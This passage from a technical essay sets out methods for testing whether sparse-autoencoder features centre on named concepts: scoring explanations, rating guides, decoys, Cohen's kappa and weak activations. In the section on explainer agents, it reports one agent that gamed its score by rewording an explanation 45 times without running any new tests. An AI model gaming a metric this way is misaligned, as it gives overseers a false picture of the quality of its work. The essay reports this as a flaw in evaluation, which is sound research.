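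In detection, the judge reads the explanation and a batch of five unmarked passages, then decides which of them activate the feature. EleutherAI's version used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature did not fire. Because the two groups differ in size, the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on each:

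$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}}+\frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{\text{all other passages}}\right)$$

Take the San Francisco feature from the table and the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge". Of the 50 activating passages, 20 are about the bridge, and suppose the judge accepts only those. It also correctly rejects all 20 random passages. The score is

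$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{50}+\frac{20}{20}\right)=\frac{0.4+1}{2}=0.70.$$

Plain accuracy would have been 40 out of 70, or 0.57. Balancing matters most for a judge that accepts every passage. Such a judge would get 50 out of 70 right, or 0.71, without using the explanation, but its balanced score would be 0.5. Paulo and colleagues later avoided the problem by using 100 passages of each kind.

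Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens. The judge receives passages with some tokens marked and classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. Correct marks surround the tokens on which the feature fired, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and incorrect marks surround other tokens from an activating passage, such as "before noon". Suppose a feature fires on the comma after a landmark's name. An explanation that mentions only landmarks could do well on detection, since every activating passage contains one, but it should do badly on fuzzing because the correct marks fall on commas.

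Fuzzing and detection scores usually agree, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across 600 features. Fuzzing scores correlate more closely with simulation scores than detection scores do (0.70 compared with 0.44), which makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both work at the level of tokens. In EleutherAI's early experiments, though, the judge was very bad at recognising wrongly marked examples, even when the marks were placed at random. Scores from different judges also aren't comparable. When Paulo and colleagues replaced a 70-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one, the median score fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.69 on detection.

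### Why a broad explanation can score as well as a narrow one

A second invented feature fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge. The table pairs each feature with each explanation and assumes that the judge applies the explanations almost perfectly.

| What the feature fires on | Explanation | Activating passages accepted | Random passages rejected | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many San Francisco landmarks | "the Golden Gate Bridge" | 20 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 0.70 |
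| Many San Francisco landmarks | "San Francisco landmarks" | 48 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 0.98 |
| The Golden Gate Bridge only | "the Golden Gate Bridge" | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| The Golden Gate Bridge only | "San Francisco landmarks" | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

For the feature that fires only on the bridge, both explanations get a perfect score, although only one is centred on the bridge. The bridge is a San Francisco landmark, so a judge using the broad explanation accepts every activating passage. That explanation would lose points only on a passage about another San Francisco landmark, such as Alcatraz, where the feature does not fire. Random samples almost never contain such a passage. If one passage in 10,000 mentions another landmark in the city, the chance that any of the 20 random passages does is about 0.2%.

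Detection therefore catches explanations that are too narrow much more reliably than ones that are too broad. In this test, a high score gives some protection against wrongly judging the feature "central", because an explanation that covers only the strongest passages will miss many of the weaker ones. It does almost nothing to prevent a wrong judgement of "not central". Fuzzing has the same weakness, since the randomly chosen wrong tokens rarely name another landmark.

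Paulo and colleagues recognise that random passages can't be used to tell whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context, because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text. They suggest taking counterexamples from passages that activate features with similar decoder directions. EleutherAI tried a version of this but hadn't fully accounted for passages that activate both features, which aren't counterexamples.

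Harder negatives would separate the two explanations of the bridge feature. One could replace ten of the random passages with ten about Alcatraz and Coit Tower, after confirming that the feature does not activate on them. The narrow explanation would still score 1.00. With the broad one, the judge would wrongly accept those ten of the 20 negatives, and the score would drop to 0.75. Harder negatives are easy to find for a survey of cities or animals, because passages about the others on the list can be used.

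### Rewarding explanations that trigger the feature

Another way to test an explanation is to write new text from it. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the result of that test to train the explainer. The researchers insert a feature's decoder direction into the explainer's internal activations, and the explainer describes the feature from that direction, without reading any passages that activate the feature.

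The researchers first trained the explainer on existing explanations from Neuronpedia. For each of several thousand further features, the explainer then wrote six candidate explanations, and another model wrote four short texts from each candidate. Each candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. The researchers paired the best candidate with a clearly worse one and trained the explainer to prefer the better one, using direct preference optimisation. They then repeated the process with the improved explainer.

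For the main evaluation, a model wrote ten new sentences from each explanation. A sentence counted as a success if it raised the feature's activation above half of its highest recorded value. At one layer of Google's Gemma 2 27B, 53.6% of sentences succeeded with SAEExplainer and 44.4% with the best baseline, which used explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. SAEExplainer had the highest success rate in all six combinations of model and layer, but it did not lead on every other measure.

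In one example, GPT-5 used activating text to explain a feature in Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". But a test sentence with several such verbs, about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it off, produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer explained the same feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing made-up titles, including "The Dog Hates Mondays", produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records.

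The zero is good evidence against the verb explanation, because that sentence should have activated the feature several times if the explanation were right. The evidence for film titles is weaker. Every "Hates" in the successful sentence was inside a title, so we can't tell whether the title matters or the capitalised word is enough. Testing a sentence such as "My neighbour Hates Mondays", where the capitalised word is not in a title, would help to distinguish the two.

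In a second example, the original explanation was too broad. Neuronpedia's default label for a feature in Gemma 2 9B was coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions, but a sentence about HTML did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer identified the feature as the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and its sentence activated the feature above the recorded maximum. A survey of programming languages that relied on the first label would have missed the Dart feature.

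He and colleagues also tested the explanations on people, using counterexamples much harder than random passages. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two texts similar in meaning, then tried to pick the one text that activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 correct answers with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.67 with Claude's, 37.33 with GPT's and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default ones, compared with 25 expected from guessing. This task is closer to what the centrality test needs than detection against random text is, because a broad explanation usually fits both texts.

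However, the training method rewards whichever explanation produces the single highest activation. If a feature peaks on the Golden Gate Bridge but also covers other landmarks, training may well favour "the Golden Gate Bridge" as the explanation. He et al. acknowledge that optimising for maximum activation comes at the expense of broader meaning. With SAEExplainer, the test may therefore miss fewer features because of vague labels but pass some that only appear to be centred on the concept.

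### Rating the explanation's specificity

*SAEVerbalizer* also trains a model to explain decoder directions, but first filters the training explanations by quality. A language model judge receives each explanation with up to twelve activating passages. It checks whether the explanation covers the marked token in each passage, then rates how consistent the passages are and how specific the explanation is, each from 1 to 5.

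The specificity rating catches faults that passage-by-passage matching misses. In the first round of filtering, a passage counts as a match if it fits any item in a comma-separated list, so "Lisbon, tax forms, sentence endings" could match every passage without describing a single pattern. The rubric gives the lowest rating to unrelated lists and unusably broad labels, and the highest to a precise, nearly complete account. An explanation entered the training set only if, in a stricter second round, it scored at least 4 on both ratings and matched at least seven of eight passages.

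A similar rating of the explanation would be useful alongside the rater's verdict. If the rater rejects a feature whose explanation scored 5, the feature probably isn't centred on the concept. If the explanation scored 2, the rejection is weak evidence about the feature, and another explanation would be worth requesting.

A hand check of 200 random features from a dictionary for Gemma 3 27B prompted all this filtering. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct explanation. That proportion could be much higher in a shortlist for a named concept, which isn't a random sample, but about half the labels were wrong even among the features with a clear pattern.

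The trained model's explanations agreed with 52.3% of the reference explanations on a broad sample of features that had passed the filter. That figure is hard to apply here because the judge counted two explanations as agreeing if one was a subset of the other. "Richard Feynman" and "physicists" would count as agreeing, even though only the first makes Feynman central.

### Agents that test and revise

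An explainer can also propose an explanation, test it on new text and revise it. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that does this, in a project that began in autumn 2025 with SPAR, a research programme. They first examined 50 explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's explanation library, and judged 19 inadequate. Seven covered the wrong range of text, seven described the input to a feature that was better understood through its effect on the model's output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

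Output features are particularly hard to test this way. For example, a feature might fire on "The capital of Portugal is" because the model is about to write "Lisbon". The activating text stops just before the name, so the explainer might describe statements about capitals, and the rater would then reject the feature even though it in effect anticipates Lisbon. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined were output features. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple explanation in terms of its input.

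The agent could write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, pairs that differed only in the suspected trigger, and difficult cases meant to disprove its current explanation. It could also amplify the feature and observe how the model's output changed. In one investigation, it tested an explanation based on the word "video" by writing sentences about music videos. The feature did not activate, and the agent concluded that it responded to recorded evidence instead.

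It didn't raise the scores, however. Across 27 features, the agent's explanations averaged 81.6% over detection, fuzzing and a text-similarity measure, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's. Human experts' explanations averaged 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that many features have no clean one-sentence explanation, which limits every method.

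Their own account suggests that the scoring is also to blame. They considered the human explanations more accurate, but the judge had trouble applying the qualifications in them. The agent also learned to optimise for the score. On one feature, it reworded its explanation over 45 attempts, without running any further tests, and gained two percentage points. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced all the automated explanations and all the evaluations, which may have favoured explanations written in its own style. With so few features, it's hard to separate these causes.

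The agent's tools may be more useful than its scores for the centrality test. A pair of sentences identical except for "Lisbon" and "Porto" directly tests whether the feature depends on Lisbon. An agent costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which would be expensive for an entire dictionary but could be worthwhile for shortlisted features where two explanations disagree.

### Labels made only of top tokens

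The simplest way to label a feature, without using an explainer, is to list the tokens on which it fires most strongly. This is especially risky for a list of single-word concepts. Many features that fire on "lead" would get the label "lead", whether they respond to the metal, to leading a team, or to the word in any sense. The rater would probably pass all of them as features for the metal.

Token lists also leave out context. For example, the "Tom" feature fires only after "Hello", and EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad for the second feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

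A token label is adequate when the surrounding words don't affect whether the feature fires. EleutherAI tested for this by picking features for which twenty or fewer distinct tokens accounted for the top 80% of activations, placing each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and recording whether the feature still fired. In GPT-2, a substantial share of features in the early layers passed. The 2024 study's dictionaries come from the middle layer, where more features are likely to depend on context, so relying on token lists there without running the check would be unwise.

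Some features cannot be explained from the tokens they fire on alone. EleutherAI found one that was active on function words and punctuation, and the explainer could not find a pattern in them. The tokens that the feature made more likely to come next were "her", "she" and "herself", and when the explainer was also given these, it identified a link to female pronouns.

### Explainer errors and the verdicts they produce

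The errors below are the most likely to change the result for a named concept. The examples are invented, except for the "Hates" feature.

| Error | What the feature fires on | Explanation | False verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | The Golden Gate Bridge only | "San Francisco landmarks" | The bridge is not central, so the dictionary seems to lack a feature it has |
| Too narrow | Many San Francisco landmarks | "the Golden Gate Bridge" | The bridge is central |
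| Wrong abstraction | "Hates" in film titles | "third-person singular verbs" | Film titles are not central; in a survey of grammar, third-person verbs are |
| A list of unrelated things | Lisbon, with scattered weak activations elsewhere | "Lisbon, tax forms, sentence endings" | Lisbon is not central, because it is only one item among several |

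## Judging whether the concept is central

After the five explanations are written, the rater decides whether each one specifically indicates the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of the feature. Two careful people could interpret this criterion differently, so anyone repeating the test should define its terms before the rating starts.

### The wording of the criterion

An explanation specifically indicates a concept if it distinguishes that concept from similar ones. "European capitals" does not specifically indicate Lisbon, because it covers Madrid and Rome equally well. The explanation doesn't have to use the concept's name. "The capital of Portugal" identifies Lisbon, and both "the element with atomic number 74" and "wolfram", another name for the metal, identify tungsten. Few raters will know every element and obscure animal on the lists, so each concept should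 come with a one-line definition and its common alternative names.

The concept also has to be the most important part of the explanation, so a rater must compare it with everything else there. Templeton and colleagues describe one of their features as "Concept of immaterial or non-physical spiritual beings like ghosts, souls, or angels." If the concept on the list were ghosts, a rater should reject the match, because the description names ghosts only as the first of three examples and would mean much the same without the word.

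The phrase about subsets allows for features that are narrower than the concept. Large dictionaries often divide a broad concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a mathematics feature that splits into separate features for algebra, geometry and other branches. If narrower features didn't count, a dictionary that had split mathematics this way might appear to have no feature for it.

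It isn't always obvious what counts as a subset. Another feature in the 2024 paper fires on text that refers to a robot or other machine as "she", "her" or "his". If the concept is robots, one rater could pass this feature because a robot called "she" is still a robot. Another could reject it because the feature seems to respond mainly to the pronoun. Both readings are reasonable, and the paper's one example of how it drew the line doesn't show which is right.

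Allowing subsets also makes the test easier for broad concepts. A feature for cherries, apples or plums would be enough to cover "fruit", but only a feature for apples or some kind of apple would cover "apple". The test is therefore uneven across a list that mixes broad and narrow concepts. The lists of cities and elements largely avoid this, because one city is rarely part of another and no element is a kind of another. Foods are more of a problem, since a pumpkin, for example, is a kind of squash.

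### "Such as" and "especially"

In the paper's example, a feature explained as mentions of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman does not count as a Feynman feature. It would count, but "just barely", if the explanation said "especially" instead of "such as".

Here is how the rule works on explanations that run from narrow to broad. All but the two from the paper are invented.

| Explanation | Verdict for Feynman |
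|---|---|
| "Richard Feynman's lectures" | Passes |
| "Richard Feynman" | Passes |
| "Mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" | Just passes |
| "Mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman" | Fails |
| "Physicists" | Fails |

Narrow explanations pass easily under the rule, but a broader one passes only if it singles the concept out. A dictionary would probably have a feature for physicists whether or not it had one for Feynman, so finding that feature is weak evidence of a feature for Feynman. A feature that responds more to Feynman than to his contemporaries is better evidence, and the word "especially" in an explanation implies that the explainer detected this pattern.

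I wouldn't put much weight on that word, though.

The explainer may not have chosen its wording carefully. Suppose 12 of the 20 passages it read mention Feynman and the other eight mention his colleagues. "Such as" and "especially" would both be accurate, and a language model might write either. If it writes each half the time, the verdict on a single explanation depends on chance, even if the rater makes no mistakes.

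Running the explainer several times would expose the problem. Five runs would produce both wordings about 94% of the time, and the researcher could then record the feature as borderline. Alternatively, the explainer could report how many passages mention its main example, and the researcher could compare that count with a threshold set in advance, such as more than half. A count is easier to check than an adverb, but using one changes the criterion, so the results wouldn't be strictly comparable with those from 2024.

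### A rating guide

A rater can apply the criterion by answering four questions in order and stopping at the first verdict.

1. Can you tell from the explanation what the feature fires on? If not, answer "unclear".
2. Does the explanation mention the concept, or a part or kind of it, by name or by description? If not, or if it uses the name in another sense, answer "not central". If you can't tell which sense it means, answer "unclear".
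3. Is everything that the explanation covers a case of the concept? If so, answer "central".
4. Does the explanation put the concept above everything else it covers, with a word such as "especially" or "mainly"? If so, answer "central" and mark the verdict as borderline. If not, answer "not central".

The invented explanations below show how this works for Lisbon and for lead, the metal.

| Concept | Explanation | Verdict | Reason |
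|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | "References to Lisbon" | Central | It covers nothing else |
| Lisbon | "The Portuguese capital" | Central | It picks out the city without naming it |
| Lisbon | "Trams and steep streets in Lisbon" | Central | It is narrower than the concept |
| Lisbon | "Portuguese cities, especially Lisbon" | Central, borderline | It is broader, but singles Lisbon out |
| Lisbon | "Portuguese cities such as Lisbon" | Not central | Lisbon is only an example |
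| Lisbon | "Lisbon, Madrid and Rome" | Not central | Lisbon is one of three equals |
| Lisbon | "European capitals" | Not central | It doesn't mention Lisbon |
| Lisbon | "The Treaty of Lisbon" | Not central | It is about a treaty named after the city |
| Lead | "The word 'lead' in any sense" | Not central | It is about a word form, and covers leading a team as well as the metal |
| Lead | "Mentions of lead" | Unclear | It could mean the metal or a lead in a race |

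Raters should choose "unclear" only when the explanation is faulty, not to avoid a difficult decision. The natural response is to ask the explainer for a new description and rate that one. If the second is no better, the researcher can count the feature as not central in the main result and report the number of such cases. Without the "unclear" option, raters have to guess, and the data doesn't distinguish those guesses from other verdicts.

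Some cases will be unclear even with a guide. "Lisbon and the surrounding region" fails at the fourth question because it covers places outside the city without giving Lisbon priority. Some raters will find that too strict, since the city gives the region its identity. Either ruling is acceptable if the raters write it down and apply it to similar explanations for Paris and Nairobi. A trial round of about thirty explanations should reveal many of these cases. The raters can discuss their disagreements, add rulings to the guide, and leave the trial explanations out of the results.

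Recording the question at which each rater stopped is also useful. If two raters tend to disagree at the second question, they probably need better definitions of the concepts. If they disagree at the fourth, the explainer's wording is more likely to be the problem.

### Setting up the ratings

The 2024 paper refers to "a human rater", in the singular. Its list of contributions credits one author, Hoagy Cunningham, with running the analysis, "including feature labeling", but doesn't say whether he also judged the explanations. The paper's account of the test gives no agreement figure and doesn't mention a second rater or any attempt to hide which dictionary an explanation came from. Readers therefore can't tell whether the verdicts were consistent.

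A repeat of the test should have at least two raters, working separately. If each judgement takes 15 seconds, one rater would need between 8 and 17 hours to judge the 2,000 to 4,000 explanations for one dictionary. Two raters covering all three dictionaries would need between 50 and 100 hours in total. If that is too much, the second rater can judge a random sample. A third person can settle disagreements, but the researchers should calculate agreement from the verdicts given before any discussion.

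Raters shouldn't know the size of the dictionary. People who expect larger dictionaries to do better may rate explanations from those dictionaries more generously, which could create part of the trend the study is measuring. The 2024 paper's feature labels begin with the dictionary's size, as in "34M/31164353", so the researcher has to remove the labels. It's best to mix explanations from all the dictionaries together and also hide each feature's rank on its shortlist.

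The order in which a rater sees the explanations also matters. A rater who sees all five explanations for Lisbon together may pass a mediocre one because the other four were worse, or may find a good one first and skim the rest, since Lisbon already has its feature. Shuffling the explanations for all the concepts together reduces both risks. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) took a similar precaution in a different rating task. They picked features at random to avoid long runs of examples from the same feature, because a person remembers earlier items, while a language model can judge each item in a fresh context.

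#### Decoys

A decoy pairs a real explanation with the wrong concept. For example, the rater might see "Porto" next to an explanation written for a Lisbon feature, with no sign that the pair is false. The right answer for a decoy is almost always "not central", so the share of decoys that a rater marks as central is an estimate of how often that rater is too lenient.

The wrong concept should come from the same family as the right one. Pairing an explanation about Lisbon with "tungsten" would catch only a rater who wasn't paying attention. Pairing "cities in northern Portugal" with "Braga" is a better test, because Braga is one of those cities and a lenient rater may accept it. Somebody has to check the pairs beforehand, however, because a related concept may be correct. A rater should accept "squash" for an explanation about pumpkins, for example, since pumpkins are a kind of squash.

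Forty decoys among 200 genuine pairs would give a rough estimate of how often a rater passes explanations that should fail. If a rater passes two of the forty, the error rate is about 5%. If the rater passes none, the true rate could still be as high as 7% or so. A rater who rejects everything would get every decoy right, so to catch raters who are too strict, the researcher can also mix in a few explanations that clearly deserve to pass, such as "Porto and its bridges" for Porto.

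### Correcting agreement for chance

Counting how often two raters give the same verdict can be misleading when most verdicts are "no", as they probably will be here. Even a concept with its own feature may have four other explanations on its shortlist that deserve to fail. Two raters who said "no" almost every time would agree almost every time, whatever they thought of the explanations.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall share of "yes" verdicts but handed them out at random:

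$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. As an invented example, suppose two raters, A and B, judge 200 explanations, five for each of 40 concepts.

| | B: central | B: not central | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: central** | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| **A: not central** | 12 | 120 | 132 |
| **Total** | 62 | 138 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 explanations, so $p_o$ is 0.85. Rater A answers "central" 34% of the time and rater B 31% of the time. By chance, both would answer "central" with probability 0.34 × 0.31, and both would answer "not central" with probability 0.66 × 0.69:

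$$p_e=0.34\times0.31+0.66\times0.69\approx0.56$$

$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.56}{1-0.56}\approx0.66$$

So the raters achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. With 200 explanations, the calculated margin of error is roughly ±0.11. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because the five explanations for each concept aren't independent.

Now suppose that central explanations are rarer. The raters agree on 10 positives and 160 negatives, and they split the remaining 30 as before. They still agree 85% of the time, but chance agreement rises to 0.78 and kappa falls to about 0.32. B now confirms only 10 of A's 28 positive verdicts, compared with 50 of 68 in the first case, so the ratings are less reliable even though the agreement rate is the same.

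Kappa is hard to interpret without the table it was calculated from, so a report should include all four counts. It should also give kappa separately for concepts, because the test is ultimately meant to determine whether a concept has at least one central feature. If A passes only the first explanation for Lisbon and B passes only the third, they disagree about two explanations but agree that the dictionary has a Lisbon feature. Any "unclear" verdicts can form a third category without changing the formula.

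### How well people agree on similar tasks

Three studies have measured how well two people agree when they judge sparse autoencoder features. Their results give a rough idea of how well people might agree on centrality, which none of the studies measured.

Paulo and Belrose used an intruder test, which doesn't require a written explanation of the feature. The judge sees five short passages. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the tokens on which the feature fires, and the intruder has random tokens highlighted so that it doesn't stand out. If the feature has a recognisable meaning, the judge should be able to spot the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

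The authors did the test themselves on 56 features from four sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. Their average accuracy was 65%, and it rose to 78% on passages from the strongest activations. It was above 80% for about a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

Two human labellers judged the same 40 features, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. This is encouraging, but the correlation measures whether they found the same features easy or hard, not how often they agreed. If one labeller had scored exactly 20 points lower than the other on every feature, the correlation would have been 1. Each labeller also saw only three to five sets of passages per feature, so the individual scores are rough.

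The intruder test has a right answer, while judging centrality depends on how someone reads a sentence. The test can't show how broad a feature is when the intruder is unrelated to the other passages. A passage about gardening is easy to spot among four about Feynman, but also among four about various physicists. To make the test useful here, the researcher would have to choose intruders on closely related topics. If people could reliably pick out a passage about Niels Bohr from four about Feynman, that would be some evidence that the feature distinguishes between the two physicists.

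In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave raters a task closer to judging the most important part of a feature. Two experts looked at each feature's most activating tokens, with examples of their context, and assigned the feature to a category such as "positive behaviors" or "character names". Under the guidelines, they had to choose the dominant category if several applied, and answer "Uncategorized" if the evidence didn't support any single reading. They agreed on 84.2% of features, with a kappa of 0.79, and a third expert settled the rest.

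That kappa is well above the 0.66 in the invented example, although the raw agreement is almost the same. It is higher because the raters had many categories to choose from, which made them less likely to agree by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of only about 0.25. A kappa from such a task is therefore a poor benchmark for a yes-or-no question.

The 84.2% figure may also be too high, because both experts could see the categories that GPT-4o had suggested. If both leaned towards the suggestion when in doubt, they would agree more often than if they had judged independently. So in the centrality test, raters shouldn't see a model's verdict before giving their own.

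In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered a model by adding a feature's direction to its internal activity, and a language model described how the output changed. A human annotator then read that description, a normal output and a steered output, and answered yes or no to whether the steered output showed the effect. A second annotator labelled the same 191 outputs, from 25 features, without seeing the first one's answers. They agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.85.

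This looks like the most relevant of the three results, because both tasks involve matching something against a short written description. But it's usually easier to see whether a text has become more theatrical than to decide whether "especially" makes Feynman the most important part of an explanation. The annotators could also compare each steered output with a normal one, which isn't possible in the centrality test. I expect agreement on centrality to be lower.

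Danilov and colleagues' control experiment gives a reason not to read too much into high agreement. At each of three layers, they also steered the model with 50 random directions, which correspond to no feature. A direction passed their filter if the model judge found its effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs in two or more groups of prompts. Of the random directions, 36 passed at the first layer, 30 at the second and 20 at the third. Their explanation is that almost any strong push visibly changes the output. So people can agree that an effect is present even when the direction has no particular meaning, just as two raters can agree that an explanation is about Feynman even when it is wrong.

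### Using a model as the rater

A language model already writes the explanations, and it would be convenient to have one judge them too. It could rate every explanation from every dictionary in an afternoon, each in a fresh context, and rate them all again whenever the guide changed.

On the related tasks, good models come fairly close to people. In the intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On the smaller set of 40, its correlation was 0.86 with one labeller, about as high as between the two people, but only 0.69 with the other. In the steering study by Danilov and colleagues, the judge, Qwen 3.7 Max, had an accuracy of 0.92 against the first annotator. It found 98% of the effects that the annotator had found, but the annotator didn't see about 10% of the effects it marked.

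The choice of model matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its scores also had the lowest correlation with the human scores of the five models, at 0.64. Even among the better models, Paulo and Belrose found that Claude's scores correlated more closely with those of the other three (0.87 to 0.91) than with the human scores (0.84). Models may therefore resemble each other in ways that they don't resemble people, so agreement between two models supports a verdict less than agreement between a model and a person.

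A model judge might also be too generous. In their main experiment, Mai and colleagues asked people and nine language models to rate how likely it was that events in two short stories were connected, such as a colleague exchanging emails with the boss just before someone else misses a promotion. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain", people averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. Four of the models also read versions with evidence against a connection and rated those below 3, so they weren't just giving high ratings to everything. The models seemed to read too much into ambiguous evidence, and an explanation that mentions Feynman among other physicists is somewhat ambiguous evidence that the feature is centred on him.

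Rating explanations is a very different task, so this doesn't prove that models will be lenient here, but it is a reason to check with the decoys. If a model passes more decoys than the human raters do, it is too lenient, and a stricter prompt may help. When Mai and colleagues told three open models to weigh alternative explanations and acknowledge uncertainty, the models' ratings of the stories fell by 17% to 26%. A prompt for this test could similarly require the model to name everything else the explanation covers before giving a verdict.

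A sensible compromise is to have the model rate every explanation and two people rate a random sample of about 200, plus every case the model marks as borderline or unclear. Only the random sample should count towards kappa, since the hard cases would lower it. If the model's kappa with each person is about as high as the kappa between the two people, there is little reason to collect human ratings for the rest. Given the margin of error on 200 explanations, a difference of 0.05 means very little, but a difference of 0.2 would be hard to dismiss as chance.

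The same comparison is worth making for each dictionary and each family of concepts, because a good overall figure can hide poor results in one of them. A model might handle cities well and still confuse the metal lead with the verb. The judge should preferably come from a different developer than the explainer, in case it favours explanations written in its own style. The report should also give the judge's exact version and prompt, since a later version may distinguish "such as" from "especially" differently.

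## Checking a positive verdict beyond the strongest activations

A rater who accepts a feature is usually relying on an explanation derived from the passages that activate it most. If a feature fires 100,000 times in a corpus, its twenty strongest activations are only 0.02% of the total. The other 99,980 could be about the same concept, a related one or nothing recognisable, and the rater would give the same verdict in each case. This is the main objection to the test, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature illustrates it well.

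### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues measured the problem for four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They chose features with straightforward meanings so that a model could score them reliably, and they don't present the four as typical. For each feature, they drew roughly 1,000 activations from the dictionary's training data and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, rate how well the feature's description fit the text.

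| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to text far from the activating token |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating token, or related to text near it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating text |

They also checked a number of the ratings by hand.

For all four features, Opus rated the text that produced strong activations as highly consistent with the description, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones were also on text about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. The transit feature even activated weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

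Robert Huben, who had worked on sparse autoencoders, used these ratings to object to the bridge feature's name. Most of the feature's activations are weak, and at the median activation Opus rated the bridge irrelevant to the text. The text around a random token on which the feature fires therefore probably has nothing to do with the bridge. Huben compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which fits only an extreme case. He also noticed that Anthropic's online feature browser takes examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, and suggested adding the share of activations in each interval. Without those shares, an interval with a handful of strong activations looks as important as one with most of the feature's activations.

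Paulo and colleagues found the same decline in features other than Anthropic's. They scored explanations on ten passages from each tenth of the activation range, and their judge recognised fewer of the activating passages as the activations weakened. The drop was steeper for explanations based on the most strongly activating passages. They point out that scoring only the strongest activations, as many evaluations do, hides this effect.

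Templeton and colleagues had already given several possible answers to the objection. One is that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so high specificity there is encouraging. A feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, so an activation of 10 shifts the vector twenty times as far as one of 0.5. That is a good reason to care more about the strong activations, but it doesn't answer the objection if the weak ones are far more common.

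The weak activations may also be meaningful. The feature might fire weakly when the model is unsure whether the bridge is relevant, or when the text mentions a related place such as another San Francisco landmark. But the authors also list possible flaws. Training may not have separated neighbouring features cleanly, features whose directions aren't quite at right angles may interfere with each other, or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. The ratings don't show which of these causes is responsible, and this matters because a wrong description could overturn the verdict, while noise would not.

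A researcher can also remove the weak activations by rounding those below a threshold to zero. Researchers have observed that this can make features more specific without substantially increasing the reconstruction error.

This evidence supports the claim that the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature fires strongly, which is narrower than the feature's name suggests. The steering experiment doesn't extend the claim to weak activations. Holding the feature at ten times its maximum made Claude begin to identify itself as the bridge. Huben contrasted this setting with a tenth of the maximum, which would have been much closer to the feature's typical activity.

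### Plain and weighted shares

Two numbers can describe how much of a feature's activity concerns the concept. Take a random sample of $n$ activations, let $a_j$ be the size of activation $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the concept is central to the text there and 0 if it isn't. The plain share counts every activation equally, and the weighted share counts each one in proportion to its size:

$$\text{plain share}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_j \qquad\qquad \text{weighted share}=\frac{\sum_j a_j z_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

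The plain share estimates specificity under a slightly stricter condition, because the concept has to be central to the text and not merely present. The weighted share better indicates how much the feature contributes to the reconstruction when the text is about the concept. Anthropic's interpretability team used a similar weighting in an evaluation on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. To prioritise strong activations, the team averaged the scores after weighting each one by its activation divided by the feature's maximum.

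The 0–3 rubric can supply the values of $z_j$, with two changes. The judge should rate the concept instead of the explanation, because a passage about Alcatraz might well score 3 for "San Francisco landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge". Only a score of 3 should count, since a 2 can mean the concept is just loosely related to the text.

Here is an invented feature with 1,000 sampled activations.

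| Size of activation | Number | About the concept | Total activation | Total on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 (100%) | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 160 | 80 (50%) | 480 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 40 (5%) | 400 | 20 |
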